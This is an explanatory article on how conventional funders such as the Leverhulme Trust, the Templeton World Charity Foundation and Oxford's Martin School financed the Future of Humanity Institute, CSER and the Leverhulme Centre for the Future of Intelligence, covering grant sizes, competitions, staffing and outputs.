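# Conventional funders of early long-term AI research centres: Leverhulme, Templeton and university endowments

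## The research centres and what makes a funder conventional

Between 2005 and 2016, academics at Oxford and Cambridge founded three research centres to study what new technology, including artificial intelligence, might do to humanity in the long run. They were the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) at Cambridge. Hardly any university departments worked on these questions at the time, and most of the funding for such work worldwide came from a few wealthy donors who already believed that advanced AI could be dangerous. The three centres took money from such donors, but they also won grants from funders that had never set out to make AI safer, including a general research trust, a European research council and an insurance company.

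### The three centres

Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* traces FHI to a stroke of luck. Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher at Oxford, heard that James Martin, an IT entrepreneur turned futurist, planned to fund forward-looking research at the university. Bostrom argued his case to the development office and, according to institute lore, sat next to Martin at a donors' dinner. In 2005 Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift in its history. Universities often keep the capital from such gifts as an endowment and spend the income. A small part of Martin's money paid for Bostrom and a few researchers for three years.

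Those researchers first worked on the ethics of human enhancement, the use of drugs or devices to improve people's abilities. One of them, Anders Sandberg, describes a gradual move towards existential risk in the institute's final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024). Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. AI became a main subject almost by accident. Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009, but its chapter on AI outgrew the rest and became *Superintelligence* (2014), a bestseller on the dangers of machines far more capable than people. In 2017 the political scientist Allan Dafoe set up a programme on the governance of AI, which grew into FHI's largest team and left the university in 2021. FHI had around 40 staff at its peak. From 2020 Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, to which FHI belonged, froze its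 hiring and fundraising, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

CSER also began with a chance meeting. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Playing with Technological Dominoes*, the philosopher Huw Price shared a taxi at a 2011 conference in Copenhagen with Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who had helped to build Skype. In CSER's *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen*, Price recalled that Tallinn thought himself as likely to die in an AI-related accident as from heart disease or cancer. The two men founded CSER in 2012 with Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal, who had been warning for a decade that humanity might not get safely through the century.

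For some time after that, CSER had famous founders and very few staff. Its first postdoctoral researchers arrived in September 2015, according to CSER's *About us*. They worked on biological risks, environmental risks, AI, and the management of "extreme technological risk". In the first grant to Cambridge from the Templeton World Charity Foundation, that last phrase meant catastrophic threats from new technology, including AI and biotechnology.

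CFI was the last of the centres to open, and it existed because of one grant. In December 2015 the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that funds research in every discipline, awarded Cambridge £10 million over ten years after an open competition, and the centre opened in 2016. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), in *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge*, named Price and the machine-learning professor Zoubin Ghahramani as its leaders. CFI partnered with Bostrom at Oxford, Murray Shanahan at Imperial College London and Stuart Russell at Berkeley, where Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI became the partner. CFI's remit was broader than CSER's concern with catastrophe and superintelligence, and included nearer-term questions such as autonomous weapons.

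The same few people worked across the three centres. Price co-founded CSER and directed CFI. Bostrom ran FHI and led CFI's Oxford branch. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, FHI's administrator, became CSER's founding executive director and developed the proposal that won the Leverhulme money. Sandberg calls FHI and CSER "sibling institutes", and since 2023 the two Cambridge centres have both been part of the university's Institute for Technology and Humanity. Because of these overlaps, the grants to the three centres are better evidence about one well-connected network that applied many times than about three independent groups.

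### What the terms mean

Long-term AI research is research on the effects of AI systems that match or exceed human abilities, rather than systems already in use when the research is done. For example, FHI and CSER proposed a joint centre on AI policy in 2015, and CSER's *£1 million grant for research into long-term impacts of artificial intelligence* (2015) quotes the abstract in which they promised work on "powerful AI systems as they come to exceed human capabilities in most domains". "Long-term" describes the systems and implies no date, so someone who expects such systems within five years can still do long-term AI research. A 2015 study of bias in lending software already in use would not count, however long the bias lasted.

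AI governance research covers the laws, institutions, policies, norms and international relations that shape how AI is built and used. The joint centre also belonged in this category because, according to *AI Researcher Nick Bostrom* (Kumar, 2016), it would develop policies for governments and industry leaders to enact. Governance research only partly overlaps with long-term AI research, which includes work that has little to do with governance, such as mathematical work on how a superhuman system might learn what people want. Some governance research is not long-term, such as a legal study of existing armed drones.

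A conventional funder supports academic research, but its purposes do not include reducing risks from advanced AI. Examples are general research trusts, research councils and university endowments. A mission-aligned funder is a donor or foundation that gives because it already wants to reduce risks from advanced AI, or existential risks generally.

The way a funder gives out its money does not determine whether it is conventional. Conventional money reached the three centres as benefactions, as project grants (money for a defined piece of work over a fixed period, with stated outputs) and through open competitions, in which applicants choose the subject and the funder picks among the bids. British funders also call an open competition "responsive mode". Mission-aligned donors can use academic procedures too. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a charity in Boston, issued a call for proposals,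 and a review panel chose among the applications much as a research council's would. The institute was still a mission-aligned funder, because it ran the call to make AI safer.

A funder's purpose matters because it affects additionality, the economists' term for the difference a grant made compared with what would have happened without it. A donor who wants to reduce AI risk will probably spend the money on AI risk even if a particular application fails, while a general research trust that turns down an AI centre may well give the money to archaeology. Conventional grants may therefore have added money to the field, but not necessarily their full amount, because the centres might have found the same sum elsewhere and the researchers might have done similar work on other grants.

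### Four funders near the line

The European Research Council belongs on the conventional side and is the easiest of the awkward cases to classify. It is a public body of the European Union that funds research in all fields on the judgment of academic panels. It gave FHI €2 million for a project on how to make decisions under deep uncertainty, where the usual advice to take precautions may be poor. It had earlier refused a joint bid from the Cambridge and Oxford groups titled "A New Science of Existential Risk", which CSER reported was highly ranked and rejected in the final round. Two decisions are limited evidence, but they are consistent with a funder that had no stake in existential risk and judged each proposal against the others it received.

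The Isaac Newton Trust also counts as conventional, although its closeness to CSER might raise doubts. Trinity College set it up in 1988, and its stated purpose is to promote learning, research and education in the University of Cambridge. Rees was Master of Trinity until 2012. A friendly connection may help an application, but it does not change a trust's purpose, and this one funds work in all subjects. The matching funds that accompanied its grant complicate the case. CSER's *Fundraising Success* announced a five-year grant from the Trust and matching funds from "generous philanthropists and foundations" for 2019 to 2024. If some of those philanthropists gave out of concern about existential risk, both kinds of funder were supporting the same researchers at once. The label can therefore describe only the funder, not the project, still less the centre.

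The University of Cambridge tells applicants to treat the Trust as a funder of last resort and to make all reasonable attempts to find money elsewhere first. If applicants follow the rule, a grant from the Trust is more likely than most to have paid for something that would otherwise not have happened. The matching money is slight evidence against additionality in CSER's case, since the centre plainly did have other donors.

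Amlin, an insurer and reinsurer, paid FHI to study the danger of insurers relying on the same risk models. Most of the industry uses the same few mathematical models to estimate losses from hurricanes and earthquakes. If a leading model is wrong, many companies misjudge the same risk at once, and a single bad season could bring down several of them. The work ended in 2015 with a system for scoring this danger. Amlin is a conventional funder on the test of purpose, since nothing in the arrangement aimed to reduce risks from AI. It is an unusual one, though, because it brought its own question to FHI, whereas a research council pays scholars to pursue questions they have chosen. Sandberg judged the research useful and indirectly linked to FHI's interests, but "not a natural fit".

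James Martin is the hardest funder to classify, because he could reasonably be called mission-aligned. He saw the 21st century as a "make or break century" in which many dangers interlocked, and he put Bostrom in a documentary. By Sandberg's account, he also spoke up for FHI on his visits to Oxford and took a special interest in its research. Research councils don't give this kind of personal support. His belief that humanity may fail this century is at least close to the view of a donor who wants to reduce existential risk.

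Martin's gift, however, created the James Martin 21st Century School, later the Oxford Martin School, whose institutes covered many subjects. FHI was one of them, and its job was to look out for long-range issues that the others did not handle. The School's director, Ian Goldin, pressed all the institutes to show how their research could change the world. The School also made new funding decisions of its own. In 2011, when FHI's first grants were running down, it approved a second large round through a programme on the future of technology. From year to year, FHI therefore dealt with a university body with broad purposes, so the Martin money counts as conventional, although Martin himself is a borderline case.

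Classifying Martin as mission-aligned instead of conventional would substantially change the account of FHI's funding, because Sandberg attributes 60% of it between 2005 and 2016 to the Martin School. If the School is conventional, FHI relied mainly on ordinary university money in its first decade. If Martin is counted as mission-aligned, FHI depended mostly on people who already shared its worries, and the evidence for conventional funding at Oxford is limited to Amlin and some European grants. His classification doesn't affect the Cambridge grants from Leverhulme and Templeton.

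### The mission-aligned money of the same years

Mission-aligned donors gave little at first. Popular Science's *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?* reported that Tallinn initially gave CSER close to $200,000 in 2012 and had given FHI more than $310,000 in total by 2018. He told the magazine that the other dangers CSER studied, such as climate change, were "really just gateway drugs" that might draw people into worrying about AI. Two other private donors, Matt Wage and Victoria Elenowitz, then added to his seed money.

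That seed money had a large effect for its size. CSER said Wage's and Elenowitz's gifts would support workshops, lectures, grant-writing and fundraising, so private donors who cared about existential risk paid for some of the staff time spent approaching conventional funders. Any estimate of what the later, larger grants achieved has to account for this, because without the seed money CSER might have had nobody to apply for them.

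The sums grew in January 2015, when Elon Musk, already an adviser to CSER, gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for a worldwide research programme after a conference on AI in Puerto Rico. The institute set aside $6 million of this for its first call. Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, reported that nearly 300 applicants had competed and 37 teams had won about $7 million, with another $4 million held back for later. The total exceeded $6 million because another funder, Open Philanthropy, had read the applications, thought that good ones would be rejected for lack of money, and added $1,186,000. FHI and CSER won $1.5 million, or about £1 million, for their joint policy centre.

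Open Philanthropy said its staff thought the extra projects were very unlikely to have won money from this call without its top-up. They also thought it fairly likely that some of the successful projects would have found support elsewhere, but they gave anyway, partly because they did not want to discourage able academics who had moved into a new subject.

GiveWell (2017) describes Open Philanthropy's origins as a partnership between GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Open Philanthropy became independent in June 2017 and has been called Coefficient Giving since November 2025. It would become FHI's most important funder. In March 2017 it recommended a grant of £1,620,452 for general support. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute* (2017) gives the reasons, including Bostrom's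 work on AI risk and the fit between the researchers' values and effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with a given amount of money. FHI then had an income of about £1 million a year, mostly from academic grants that were "lumpy and hard to predict". It planned to put £1 million of the new money into its reserves so that it could offer people jobs without waiting for the result of its next grant application.

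The largest award followed in July 2018. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute* lists it as up to £13,428,434 over three years for work on AI, biosecurity and what FHI called macrostrategy, the study of which considerations matter most for humanity's future. Part of the money depended on successful hiring. Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute* (2018) puts the up-front commitment at £6 million and describes the donation as the largest in the history of the Faculty of Philosophy. Sandberg wrote that a large part went unspent because the faculty had little administrative capacity for hiring and then stopped hiring altogether.

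The Leverhulme grant of 2015 was very large by comparison. At about $15 million, it was 50% larger than Musk's entire programme, and it went to one centre and its partners, while Musk's first round was split among 37 teams. None of the mission-aligned gifts to FHI or CSER up to 2017 came near it, but the 2018 award to FHI was larger. That award promised up to £4.5 million a year for three years, whereas CFI and its partners had £1 million a year for ten.

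## The Leverhulme Trust: an open competition that chose AI

The University of Birmingham describes the Leverhulme Trust as an independent charity, dating from 1925, that gives grants and scholarships for research and education. The Trust began after the death of William Lever, a soap manufacturer and philanthropist, according to *£10 million Leverhulme centre wins funding to investigate the holobiont* in the Imperial College student newspaper Felix. Its remit is broad but excludes medical and clinical research.

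Most of the Leverhulme Trust's awards go to individual scholars and small teams. In its January 2015 newsletter, the Trust reported recent awards to an archaeologist, to investigate whether some "Norman" castle mounds were really prehistoric, and to a historian, to study the science of gems in early modern France (Leverhulme Trust, 2015). About a third of the Trust's spending went on project grants like these.

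### The call of December 2014

On 10 December 2014 the Trust announced a competition to set up Leverhulme Research Centres at British universities. Each winner could receive up to £10 million over ten years, compared with at most £1 million over four or five years from the Trust's award for a researcher who wanted to build a team.

The Trust let applicants choose the subject, provided it was "a topic of significance to contemporary societies". A centre had to draw on several disciplines, preferably in a new combination, and be capable of winning an international reputation. The Trust also wanted "disruptive" thinking that could transform a field, and it reminded applicants that it was known for supporting research that was "perhaps somewhat higher risk". Risk here meant the chance that the research would fail, not existential risk.

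Each university could lead only one bid. This kept the number of applications manageable for the Trust, but it also left much of the choosing to the universities. Fundermental's *Picking Winners* (2015), a column by a university research manager, describes how one university chose. The manager's office advertised the scheme to academics and gave them a month and a half to submit three pages on any idea that fitted. Ten groups applied, and a panel drawn from several faculties picked one. The manager then sent a letter of congratulation to the winners and nine "letters of condolence" to the other groups.

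The panel found this hard because the ten proposals were on unrelated subjects, which made comparing them "apples and pears". It also had to guess what the Trust would like from guidelines that the manager called "somewhat scant". According to the column, the Trust wanted a centre so new that it had no equivalent anywhere in the world, but it also wanted a realistic plan. Academics kept asking what "disruptive thinking" meant. When the manager telephoned the Trust to find out, the staff were surprised by the question and said it meant something out of the ordinary that would change how people think and work.

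The column describes only one research office, and some universities may have had an obvious candidate, but it shows that the Trust's directors and reviewers saw only a fraction of the ideas that the call prompted. Each university could lead only one bid, so the Trust could consider a proposal on AI only if a university chose it as that bid. The decision to back AI was therefore partly Cambridge's, and the university gave up the chance to lead a bid on anything else.

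The limit applied only to the lead university, however. Oxford could join Cambridge's bid as a partner and still lead its own, which made it much easier to bring the field's few existing groups together in one application.

### The four winners

The Trust picked four centres at the end of 2015. In its next newsletter, the Leverhulme Trust (2016) listed them with their leaders:

- The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, under Huw Price at Cambridge, would develop a new research field on the long-term impacts of AI.
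- A centre for forensic science, under Sue Black at Dundee, would try to shake up a discipline that the newsletter accused of "inertia".
- A centre for functional materials design, under Andrew Cooper at Liverpool, would combine chemistry with computer science to design materials at the atomic scale.
- A centre for climate change mitigation, under David Beerling at Sheffield, would work on ways to limit global warming.

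AI was one of four subjects with little in common, which is unsurprising because the call left the subject open. The Trust's director, Gordon Marshall, presented the centres as a vote of confidence in British researchers at a time when money for scholarship was tight. Trinity College, Cambridge's *Pioneering intelligent futures* quotes him at some length on this, and he doesn't mention AI in the quoted passage.

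### How Cambridge wrote its bid

Ó hÉigeartaigh led the work on the proposal at CSER. The call came out nine months before CSER's first postdoctoral researchers arrived, so very few people must have done the early drafting. CSER's private donors may have paid for some of it, although no public accounts link a particular gift to this bid.

Cambridge's Centre for Research in the Arts, Social Sciences and Humanities (CRASSH), an established centre larger than CSER and with no special concern about AI, also supported the application. Trinity College credits both centres with "pivotal roles", though people sometimes remember only CSER's. In the announcement by the University of Cambridge (2015), Price said that such an ambitious proposal, across four universities and many disciplines, could not have happened without CRASSH.

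The bid had a hub-and-spoke structure, with the main centre at Cambridge and smaller branches at Oxford under Bostrom, Imperial under Shanahan and Berkeley under Russell. Academics at the university in the Fundermental column had asked whether the Trust would want this structure. All three branch leaders were already well known for their work on AI. Russell thought that the arrival of human-level AI would be "the biggest event in human history". At Oxford, FHI took part alongside its parent body, the Oxford Martin School.

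FHI's presence also helped Cambridge answer a possible objection. The Trust wanted centres without an equivalent elsewhere, but FHI had been studying the long-run effects of AI for years. Oxford Martin School's *£10 million grant for research into impacts of machine intelligence* (2015) called FHI the world's largest institute working on technical and policy responses to the prospect of smarter-than-human AI. A reviewer could reasonably have asked why Cambridge needed another centre. With FHI in the bid, Cambridge could present the new centre as a way to connect scattered groups and add disciplines that FHI lacked. Bostrom said the money would let FHI expand its own research, and he described the subject as a "fledgling field".

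### What the bid promised

Descriptions of CFI's remit differ on how much wider it was than CSER's. The Trust's newsletter mentioned only the long-term impacts of AI. The University of Cambridge promised to explore the opportunities and challenges of AI "both short and long term". Ó hÉigeartaigh, writing for the Future of Life Institute's readers, put the "long-term safe and beneficial development of AI" at the centre's core and said that it would build on the agenda of the institute's Puerto Rico conference. He then added some near-term subjects, and philosophical questions about machines more intelligent than people.

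These three accounts are compatible. Each presents the same centre to a different audience, and Ó hÉigeartaigh naturally stressed safety to people who had just distributed millions from Elon Musk to make AI safer. All three include the long-term effects of AI, so the grant certainly paid for some long-term AI research, but none specifies how much of the £10 million would go to it. The centre's broad scope probably made the bid easier for a general research trust to support, and it left CFI's leaders free to move money towards questions about systems already in use.

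In the university's announcement, Ó hÉigeartaigh said that CFI would take CSER's work on high-level AI and "place those concerns in a broader context". His examples were different kinds of intelligence, the responsible development of technology, and drones and autonomous weapons. Some of this is AI governance research, but the study of different kinds of intelligence is closer to philosophy and cognitive science. Price wrote in *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*, a piece for a philosophy of science newsletter, that the centre's ten projects at the time ranged from aligning AI with human values to the stories people tell about AI.

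### Why the grant has two dates

Cambridge announced the grant on 3 December 2015, and the Trust counted it among its awards for that year. The centre opened in October 2016, and Stephen Hawking spoke at its launch. Accounts that date the grant to 2016 are referring to this opening.

The gap was mostly due to hiring. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote in December 2015 that the first priority was to find an executive director, who would start in October, and that research posts would probably begin in April 2017. On that schedule, new researchers would start work more than two years after the Trust's call. That was slow for a fast-changing subject. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from the London company DeepMind, beat one of the world's best players in March 2016, between the award and the opening.

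The delay also affects when the money runs out. Ten years from the award would have ended in December 2025, but ten years from the opening ends in October 2026. Some of the money may last a little past both dates if most of the researchers started in 2017 and the Trust allows it.

### The size of the grant

CFI received £1 million a year, about as much as FHI's total income in 2017, but had to share it among four universities. An equal split would have given each £250,000, though Cambridge, as the lead, presumably kept more.

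Ó hÉigeartaigh expected the grant to create about ten postdoctoral posts across the partners. The University of Cambridge's job advertisement *Postdoctoral Research Associate In Digital Minds (Fixed Term)* (2026) lists a salary of £37,694 to £46,049 a year for a postdoctoral researcher at CFI. Ten people on that scale would cost about £380,000 to £460,000 a year in salaries alone. Pay was lower in 2016, but employers also pay pension contributions and national insurance, so the posts would have taken something like half of the annual £1 million. The rest had to cover the centre's director, administration and events.

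The universities probably also contributed resources. The University of Glasgow's *Leverhulme Centenary Research Centres 2027*, a guide for its own applicants, warns that past Leverhulme centres have needed "significant in-kind contributions", usually things like academics' time and office space. If Cambridge and its partners made such contributions, the Leverhulme grant drew extra university resources into the subject, and £10 million understates what conventional funders spent on CFI by an unknown amount.

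For the Trust, the grant was a moderate commitment. CFI accounted for about 9% of the £110 million it awarded in 2015, and the four centres together for about 36%, if the Trust counted each centre at its full value. But the money was spread over a decade, so CFI received an average of about £1 million a year, less than 1% of the 2015 total.

### Did the Trust keep choosing AI?

The Trust has completed four rounds of the competition. If it had developed a lasting interest in AI, one might expect more AI centres among the later winners.

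Neither the second nor the third round funded a centre on AI, so CFI was the Trust's only one for most of a decade. Research Professional News reported that the 2018 awards went to a centre on wildfires at Imperial, one on demographic science at Oxford and one at York on biodiversity in the Anthropocene, the proposed name for an age in which people dominate the planet. In the third round, Imperial won a centre on the holobiont (an animal or plant together with the microbes that live on and in it), Oxford won one on nature recovery, and Cambridge won its second centre, to study the origins and extent of life in the universe.

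The Trust chose an AI centre again in its fourth round, which opened in February 2024. Applicants could still choose the topic, but this time the Trust wanted bids "strongly led by the Arts, Humanities and Social Sciences", according to the call that Bournemouth University circulated to its staff. On 9 April 2025 the Trust announced three winners, including the Leverhulme Centre for Algorithmic Life at Durham and a centre on humanity and space at Leicester. Durham University's *Durham to launch Leverhulme Centre for Algorithmic Life* (2025) names the Durham centre's director as Louise Amoore, a political geographer who has written on the ethics of machine learning and the use of algorithms at borders.

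The Durham centre, the Leverhulme Centre for Algorithmic Life, has the same terms as CFI, £10 million over ten years, and a similar network of partners, in York, Edinburgh, Amsterdam and North Carolina. Unlike CFI, it studies algorithms that already shape people's futures, and it gives decisions about welfare, immigration and healthcare as examples. This is not long-term AI research, though some of it will surely count as AI governance research. A professor of international law leads one of its research groups, at Edinburgh (University of Edinburgh, *Professor Nehal Bhuta to lead research cluster in £10 million Leverhulme Centre*, 2025). The centre began to recruit in October 2025, according to Durham University's *International research centre launches to explore impact of AI and algorithms* (2025).

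At least two of the thirteen centres from the four rounds are therefore about AI, and they came nearly ten years apart. Hardly anyone could have proposed a second centre for long-term AI research in 2024, so the lack of one doesn't show that the Trust had lost interest. The Trust had closed that round to universities that already hosted two Leverhulme centres, and the University of Oxford told its staff that it could join other universities' bids but not lead one. Cambridge had CFI and the Leverhulme Centre for Life in the Universe (Cambridge Network, *Cambridge launches new Leverhulme Centre for Life in the Universe*), so the rule seems to have excluded it too. These two universities had the best-known groups in the field. The Trust also told applicants not to duplicate existing work on a comparable scale, so anyone else who proposed to study the long-term future of AI would have had to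 explain how the plan differed from CFI.

I think the simplest reading is that the Trust's lasting interest is in ambitious multidisciplinary bids, and that it funds AI research when a good bid happens to be about AI.

The centenary awards will be a further test. In July 2025 the Trust marked its hundredth year with an extra £100 million for British research, on top of the £120 million it normally spends each year, according to Times Higher Education's *£100 million investment ‘shows confidence’ in blue-sky research* (2025). Half of the extra money will fund new research centres, up to five of them according to EuropaWire's *Leverhulme Trust Newsroom*. The competition opens in February 2027, with outline proposals due in June. The Trust has told universities that it doesn't intend to restrict the disciplines this time, so computer scientists and philosophers would be equally welcome to lead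 bids.

Each university may still lead only one bid, and the contests inside universities have become longer and more formal since 2014. The University of Bath's *Selection process for Leverhulme Centenary Centres* (2026) describes a process that began in May 2026 and will reduce the field to three teams, then to one around December. Glasgow's panel will choose in January 2027, before the Trust opens the scheme. Anyone proposing a new AI centre therefore has to persuade colleagues from other departments months before the Trust reads the proposal.

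The Trust has started to describe its earlier AI work differently. *Research funding requires research capacity*, a Wonkhe article about the centenary money, lists "ethical AI" among the subjects to which past centres have contributed, presumably referring to CFI. In January 2016 the Trust had spoken of "the long-term impacts of artificial intelligence". Two words in a list are weak evidence, but they suggest that the Trust now values CFI for something broader than the concern with superhuman machines that led to the bid.

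### CFI as the ten years end

CFI had been open for ten years in October 2026. Neither the Trust nor the university appears to have announced whether the grant will be renewed. CFI could not obviously get a second grant through the Research Centres competition. The centenary money is for new centres, and a bid to continue CFI's work under another name would break the 2024 rule against duplication, if the Trust keeps that rule.

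The centre has not closed, however. It has been housed in the Institute for Technology and Humanity since November 2023, and the institute still listed it in September 2026 alongside CSER and the Centre for Human-Inspired AI. In July 2026 the institute also reported on CFI members' part in an EU scientific panel. The institute has its own manager and co-directors and answers to Cambridge's School of Arts and Humanities. This gives CFI an administrative home that doesn't depend on the Leverhulme grant, but it doesn't in itself provide a budget for researchers.

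Some of that budget has come from project grants. In February 2022 Cambridge announced €1.9 million for work at CFI on preventing AI from undermining "core human values", an award listed on the University of Cambridge's *Stephen Cave* page. This was about £1.6 million at the time, or more than a year and a half of the Leverhulme money. The American military research agency DARPA funded another project, on measuring the cognitive abilities of AI systems and how general those abilities are. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Research Assistant (Part Time, Fixed Term)*, a job advertisement for the DARPA project, offered a little over nine hours' work a week.

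CFI kept hiring as its ten-year grant ran out. The post whose salary gives a guide to CFI's costs was for a researcher on the moral psychology of digital minds, the study of how people think about machines that might have minds of their own. It was due to start in May 2026 and last two years, so somebody has agreed to pay for at least one researcher until 2028. But funding for a single project would cover that, which makes the post poor evidence that CFI has replaced its core grant.

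The University of Cambridge is seeking other donors through its fundraising page, *The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*, which invites gifts from philanthropists and companies that share the centre's mission "to advance AI as a force for good". Donors who respond would already care about AI, which the Leverhulme Trust did not need to, and might have firmer views about what CFI should study. Companies that sell AI would also have a commercial interest in CFI's findings.

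The same page lists branches at Imperial and Berkeley but none at Oxford, where FHI closed in 2024. In 2015 Ó hÉigeartaigh had hoped that ten years of secure money would let talented people make lasting careers in the field, and he wrote that the team would try to build longer-lasting funding on top of it. The grant kept the centre going for a decade, far longer than most project grants would have. CFI's publicly known funding for the years after 2026 is still mostly for particular projects with their own end dates.

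## The Templeton World Charity Foundation: project grants for extreme technological risk

For most of its history, CSER has depended on grants for particular projects. Two came from the Templeton World Charity Foundation, which awarded Cambridge about $4.35 million for work on catastrophic risks between 2015 and 2022. That was less than a third of what the Leverhulme Trust gave CFI and its partners, but the first grant began when CSER had just hired its first researchers.

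### Two charities with the Templeton name

The Wall Street financier John Templeton, who died in 2008, gave his name to more than one charity. The best known is the John Templeton Foundation, which awards the annual Templeton Prize for contributions to "life's spiritual dimension". In 2011 it was worth about $2.1 billion and gave away about $70 million a year, roughly half of it to scientific fields, according to *For the love of God... scientists in uproar at £1m religion prize* (Connor, 2011). The Templeton World Charity Foundation, which funded CSER, is a separate charity. The distinction matters here because Rees and Price had both previously received money from the John Templeton Foundation.

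Two grants that the World Charity Foundation made to Oxford shortly before CSER's give an idea of its usual interests. One provided $1,152,955 for *Information at the Quantum Physics/Statistical Mechanics Nexus*, a project on the role of information in physics. The other provided $2,820,697 for *Experimental Tests of Quantum Reality*, a project to find out which aspects of reality experiments can investigate. Both projects mixed physics with philosophy, and the foundation classed them as big-question research.

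CSER's first grant was about as large as the bigger of these, but the foundation filed both it and CSER's second grant under "Other Charitable Purposes". The category is only weak evidence of motive, but it suggests that catastrophic risk lay outside the foundation's main programme, which supports counting the foundation as a conventional funder.

In its own publicity, the Templeton World Charity Foundation says it supports CSER to understand better "the threats facing our world". The description of the first grant ends with a more ambitious hope, that the project will "substantially reduce the long-term risk" that technology wipes out our species. A mission-aligned donor would want that, but the Cambridge applicants presumably wrote the description, since it refers to what "we" hope to do.

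### A model for a whole class of risks

The first grant, number 0128, gave $2,744,668 to the project Managing Extreme Technological Risk. Huw Price directed the project, which ran from October 2015 to September 2018. At the exchange rate in the Leverhulme announcement, the grant was worth about £600,000 a year to one centre, while CFI's four universities shared £1 million a year.

Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Managing Extreme Technological Risk* begins its case for the project with familiar dangers, such as asteroids and nuclear war. New technologies may soon add to them. Biotechnology could put the power to do catastrophic harm into very few hands, and AI could "take it out of our hands altogether". Scientists had paid little serious attention to these risks, so nobody could say with confidence how large they were.

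The applicants proposed to study extreme technological risks together rather than one technology at a time. They planned to start with a preliminary model of everything that the study and management of such risks would need, put parts of it into practice, and revise it in light of what worked. By "model" they meant something like a general method or plan, not one set of equations for every danger. They reasoned that an engineered pandemic and an uncontrollable AI system pose some of the same problems. Neither has happened before, so there is no record from which to estimate its probability, and a society that waits to learn from the first one may not recover from it.

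On its page for the project, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk also hypothesised that researchers from many disciplines would find new insights if they studied these risks together in one centre, with close links to technologists and policymakers. The hypothesis was reasonable, but the project could hardly test it because it had no comparison group of similar researchers working apart. It is also difficult to think of a result that would have counted against the hypothesis. The grant is better understood as money to build a research group than as an experiment in how to organise one.

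### The subprojects and the people

Parts of the plan existed before the grant began. That spring, the recruitment notice *One week left for CSER researcher applications* (Sean OH and Ryan, 2015) listed three "shovel-ready" subprojects, each with a senior adviser. Partha Dasgupta would advise on ethics and evaluation, William Sutherland on horizon-scanning, and Robert Doubleday, of Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy, on responsible innovation. In October 2015, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (2015) included a fourth subproject, on the culture of science, when it advertised posts for the new grant.

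The evaluation subproject was about how to weigh very unlikely but enormous disasters. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis multiplies the size of a loss by its probability. Even a tiny probability of human extinction can therefore outweigh almost any everyday harm, and the result depends heavily on how much one values people not yet born. The researcher would examine whether this method still gives sensible answers in such cases, and how to decide when moral theories disagree.

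Researchers on the culture of science subproject suspected that scientific habits are in some ways badly suited to managing extreme risks, and investigated whether "tweaking" them would help. One of their topics was inductive risk, the danger of doing harm by accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one. Scientists normally want strong evidence before they accept a surprising claim. That works well if they can correct an error later, but less well if the claim is that a planned experiment could cause a catastrophe.

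Responsible innovation was the closest of the four to AI governance research. It examined how to make developers of powerful technologies more aware of risk without discouraging innovation, and what could be learned from earlier attempts to govern technology. Its examples included AI, biotechnology and geoengineering. Horizon-scanning, in which groups of experts try to spot important developments before they become widely known, was more practical. Several papers on CSER's page for the project cover ways to make these judgments more reliable. In one procedure, experts investigate a question, discuss it and give estimates, which the organisers then combine.

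Ó hÉigeartaigh described the resulting team in *Managing Extreme Technological Risk*, an interview whose transcript the foundation published. The interview dates from about 2017, since he referred to AlphaGo's victory of March 2016 as last year's. He said the grant paid for five postdoctoral researchers, advised by senior Cambridge academics. The October notice covered three of these posts. The other two researchers were probably Bonnie Wintle, who came to lead the horizon-scanning, and Yang Liu, a philosopher from Columbia University, because Ó hÉigeartaigh mentioned both their subjects when he listed the team's work.

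Liu's position is the best evidence that Templeton money paid for long-term AI research. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (2015) told the effective altruism community that Liu would work on problems in decision theory, the mathematical study of rational choice, "that relate to long-term AI". Liu would also help to connect university researchers with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that studied how to make advanced AI safe. Ó hÉigeartaigh later explained that he wanted a formal framework in which researchers could prove things about how an AI system would decide, instead of hoping that it would think as people do, because it may operate on quite different principles.

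The grant also paid for an academic project manager, the kind of role Ó hÉigeartaigh called "our biggest bottleneck". The manager's duties included helping the researchers and professors secure more funding. Private donors had earlier paid for CSER's grant-writing, which part of the Templeton grant now funded. Catherine Rhodes held the post and had become CSER's executive director by 2019.

Other funders paid for CSER's specialists in synthetic biology, environmental tipping points and AI policy. Ó hÉigeartaigh said the Templeton project was the core around which these posts could grow, and he called the foundation's support "absolutely central" to the centre's recent success. He also thought traditional funders would not easily have paid for such far-reaching, interdisciplinary work. He was speaking on camera for the foundation, so some praise is to be expected, but his account fits the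 European Research Council's earlier rejection of CSER's bid.

### What came out of the first grant

The foundation lists eight publications under the grant. Two are about whether someone who is still deciding whether to do something can meaningfully assign a probability to doing it, a puzzle in decision theory. Some philosophers think they can't, because deliberation "crowds out" prediction. The same puzzle could arise for a machine that has to reason about its own future choices. Two more publications are about horizon-scanning, one in biological engineering. The other four cover patents on controversial biotechnologies, the role of narrative in reconstructing the past, ways to estimate the probability of existential catastrophe, and the long-run development of AI.

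Only the last of these is clearly about AI, and the paper on narrative seems not closely related to any catastrophe. The paper on probabilities is more directly useful and criticises CSER's own field. Its abstract, which the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (2020) reprinted in a progress report, concludes that no single method of estimating existential risk is best, and that people in the field often repeat figures from poor applications of a method although better ones exist.

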